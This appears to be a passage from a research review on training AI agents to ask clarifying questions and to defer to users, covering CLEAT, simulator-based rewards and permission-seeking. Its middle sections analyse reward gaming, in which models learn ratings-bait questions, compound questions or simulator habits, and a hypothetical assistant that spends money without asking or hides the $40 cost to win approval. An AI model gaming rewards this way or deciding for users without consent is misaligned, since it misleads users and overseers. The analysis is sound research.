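A question can look useful because the task succeeded afterwards, even if the agent would have succeeded anyway. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, deal with this by running the same task both ways. From one point in a conversation, the agent asks about some matter z and carries on. From the same point, with the same simulated user, it also carries on without that question. The value of the question is the difference between the average results:

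g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here h is the conversation so far, Q is the expected result if the agent asks about z, and V is the expected result if it goes ahead. An agent that goes ahead may still choose to ask something later.

The quantity g resembles the value of information, except that it measures what this particular agent does with the answer. It can therefore be negative if the agent tends to misuse answers, as the Llama 2 models did with translations.

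The value of asking also changes as the agent learns. Suppose an agent gets the dinner right in 60 percent of runs when it goes straight ahead, and in 90 percent when it first asks what the team ate last time. Asking raises its success rate by 30 percentage points. If the agent later learns to look up last month's order, it may succeed in 88 percent of runs without asking, and the same question adds only 2 points. An agent that still relied on the old estimate would bother the user for information it could find itself.

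CLEAT therefore trains the agent together with a small controller that predicts the value of each possible question and asks the best one if its predicted value is above zero. REVOIR makes a similar comparison without training, but it has to simulate the replies each time it considers a question, while CLEAT does most of that work beforehand.

With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7 percent, against 50.5 percent for the next best method and 26.7 percent for the untrained model. Several of the other margins were under two points, which is within the variation between runs. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points, as expected if the value of questions had shifted. Choosing which questions to practise based on predicted value worked better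 than choosing them based on information gain in all six settings where they compared the two.

One of the tests included complete requests as well as vague ones, so an agent could fail by asking too much. CLEAT chose correctly whether to ask 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for the best alternative. But in a test where requests lacked several pieces of information, it settled every missing point in only about 35 percent of tasks.

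### How a model can earn the reward without helping

Each of these rewards stands in for something that is harder to measure, and a model learns whatever earns it. Take a dinner request for ten people that leaves out the colour of the napkins, which nobody cares about, and a nut allergy. The table shows which questions three of the rewards would encourage:

| Question | Share of hidden details recovered | Information gain | Better result than going ahead |
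|---|---|---|---|
| How many people are coming? | No | No | No |
| Red napkins or white? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is anyone allergic to nuts? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What should I know about the food, the table, the budget and the delivery? | Yes, most of all | Yes, most of all | Yes, most of all |

Only the last reward is unaffected by napkins. All three favour long compound questions, because these draw out the most information and none of the rewards includes a penalty for the effort of answering, except that CLEAT subtracts one where a benchmark specifies it. The assistant that M R and colleagues trained moved in this direction. When they checked the simulated user's replies, 31 percent revealed two or more hidden details, because the assistant had asked about a topic, such as the background, and received several details at once. They conclude that the assistant was not exploiting the simulator,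 since the user volunteered almost nothing beyond the topic. That seems fair, but the broader questions still gave people more to read and write.

A fixed penalty per question would make this worse, since a model could avoid most of it by merging five questions into one. A fairer penalty would count interruptions and answers separately, like the earlier formula for combining questions. Wu and colleagues come closest by penalizing length, but their penalty is capped, so once a conversation is long enough to reach the cap, further questions add no penalty.

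A reward can also favour questions that merely look good. Deng and colleagues trained one version of their model using a language model's rating of each question's quality as the reward. On retail tasks like those in its training, it did as well as a version rewarded for information gain. On airline tasks, which were new to both, it succeeded 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent for the other version and 14.3 percent for an agent that asked nothing. The test included only 50 airline tasks, but the result suggests that the model had learned to write questions that would get high ratings.

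Deng and colleagues warn that if a simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the model will learn to ask vague questions. They trained with a simulated user that gave information only when a question was specific and relevant.

A model may also adapt to the habits of the program that plays the user. The 72 percent win rate in STaR-GATE fell to 65 percent when a second language model played the user, and to 62 percent at best with a third. Andukuri and colleagues note that those two models may have been worse at the role, and recommend training with several simulators. Zhang and colleagues used one simulator for training and another for testing to guard against this problem. The human study of the image assistant is more reassuring than either of these studies because the assistant's questions still helped when people answered them.

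### What training for deference would need

These methods teach a model to ask when the answer is likely to improve the result. A deferential model must also ask on behalf of people who are easy to overlook, avoid questions that would be a nuisance, and leave some decisions to the user even when it can predict what they would choose. Researchers have tried some of the steps this would require.

How well a trained AI serves minority users depends on which users appear in its training. In the mathematical dinner model with ten missing details and a minority of one in ten, guessing gave users an average of 8.2 and asking one question gave 7.38. An AI trained on users in those proportions and rewarded for the average would learn to guess. If the developers drew half of the simulated users from each group, guessing would average 5 and asking would still average 7.38, so the AI would learn to ask.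 Majority users would be worse off than if it guessed, and someone has to decide whether that is fair.

Zhang and colleagues already do something like this. They create one simulated user for each different answer the annotators gave, so a rare reading counts as much as a common one. They also keep the annotators' answers separate instead of reducing them to a majority choice. But they used factual questions, and none of the training experiments described here aimed to protect people with unusual tastes.

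Examples where the model shouldn't ask are easier to supply, and several methods include them in some form. The tie-breaking rule and CLEAT's comparison with going ahead both do this. The reward that Deng and colleagues use is zero when the model doesn't ask, so a question that leaves the model less certain of the user's goal scores worse than not asking. CLARITI asked nothing about one fault for which GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, although its designers think this was a by-product of the reward. By contrast, the image assistant's training requests all had something missing, so it was never trained on one that needed no question.

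Calibration is harder. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that models' probabilities are often well calibrated after pretraining but lose that calibration when developers train the models on people's ratings. CLEAT's controller learns from the squared gap between the value it predicted for a question and the value measured in the paired runs. This pushes its predictions towards the true average, at least for situations like those in its training.

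Training on simulated dinners would work least well for rare disasters. If one simulated team in a hundred includes someone with a nut allergy, there is about a 60 percent chance that 50 practice dinners will include no such team. Asking about nuts would then have gained nothing, and a controller trained only on those dinners would learn to give the question no value. Developers could include more teams with allergies in the practice and correct for the higher rate afterwards, or write a rule that the assistant always asks about allergies.

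Almost all of these simulated users know from the start what they want and never change their minds, unlike the people Holter and colleagues describe. A model trained on fixed answers might treat a user's first reply as final. *DiscoverLLM* takes a step towards fixing this by simulating users who form some preferences only after reading a draft. Huang and colleagues list changing goals as a problem CLEAT does not yet address. Their method would also be difficult to use with real people, who can't answer a question and then go back to before it was asked.

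Training an assistant to ask for permission requires a different kind of reward. In the earlier example, the user is 97 percent likely to approve a menu that costs $40 too much. If a welcome order earns 10, an unwelcome one earns 2 and asking a question subtracts 1, as before, then spending the money without asking averages 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 2 = 9.76. Asking first earns at most 9. Every reward in this section that depends on the result would therefore train the assistant to spend without asking, and better training would only make it more confident in doing so.

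A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant makes a reserved decision without permission. In this case, any penalty above 0.76 would make it ask. The size of the penalty has to come from a written principle about whose decision it is, like those OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their models, because the results favour spending. None of the training experiments described here rewards a model for following such a principle.

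Such a reward would also need safeguards. A model rewarded more when users say yes could learn to ask when they are likely to approve without reading, or to mention the better menu and leave out the $40. Training would have to reward respecting a refusal as much as getting an approval, and check that the question told the user what they were agreeing to. AM-Bench already scores an agent's task completion and rule-following separately, and developers could start by using both scores as rewards.
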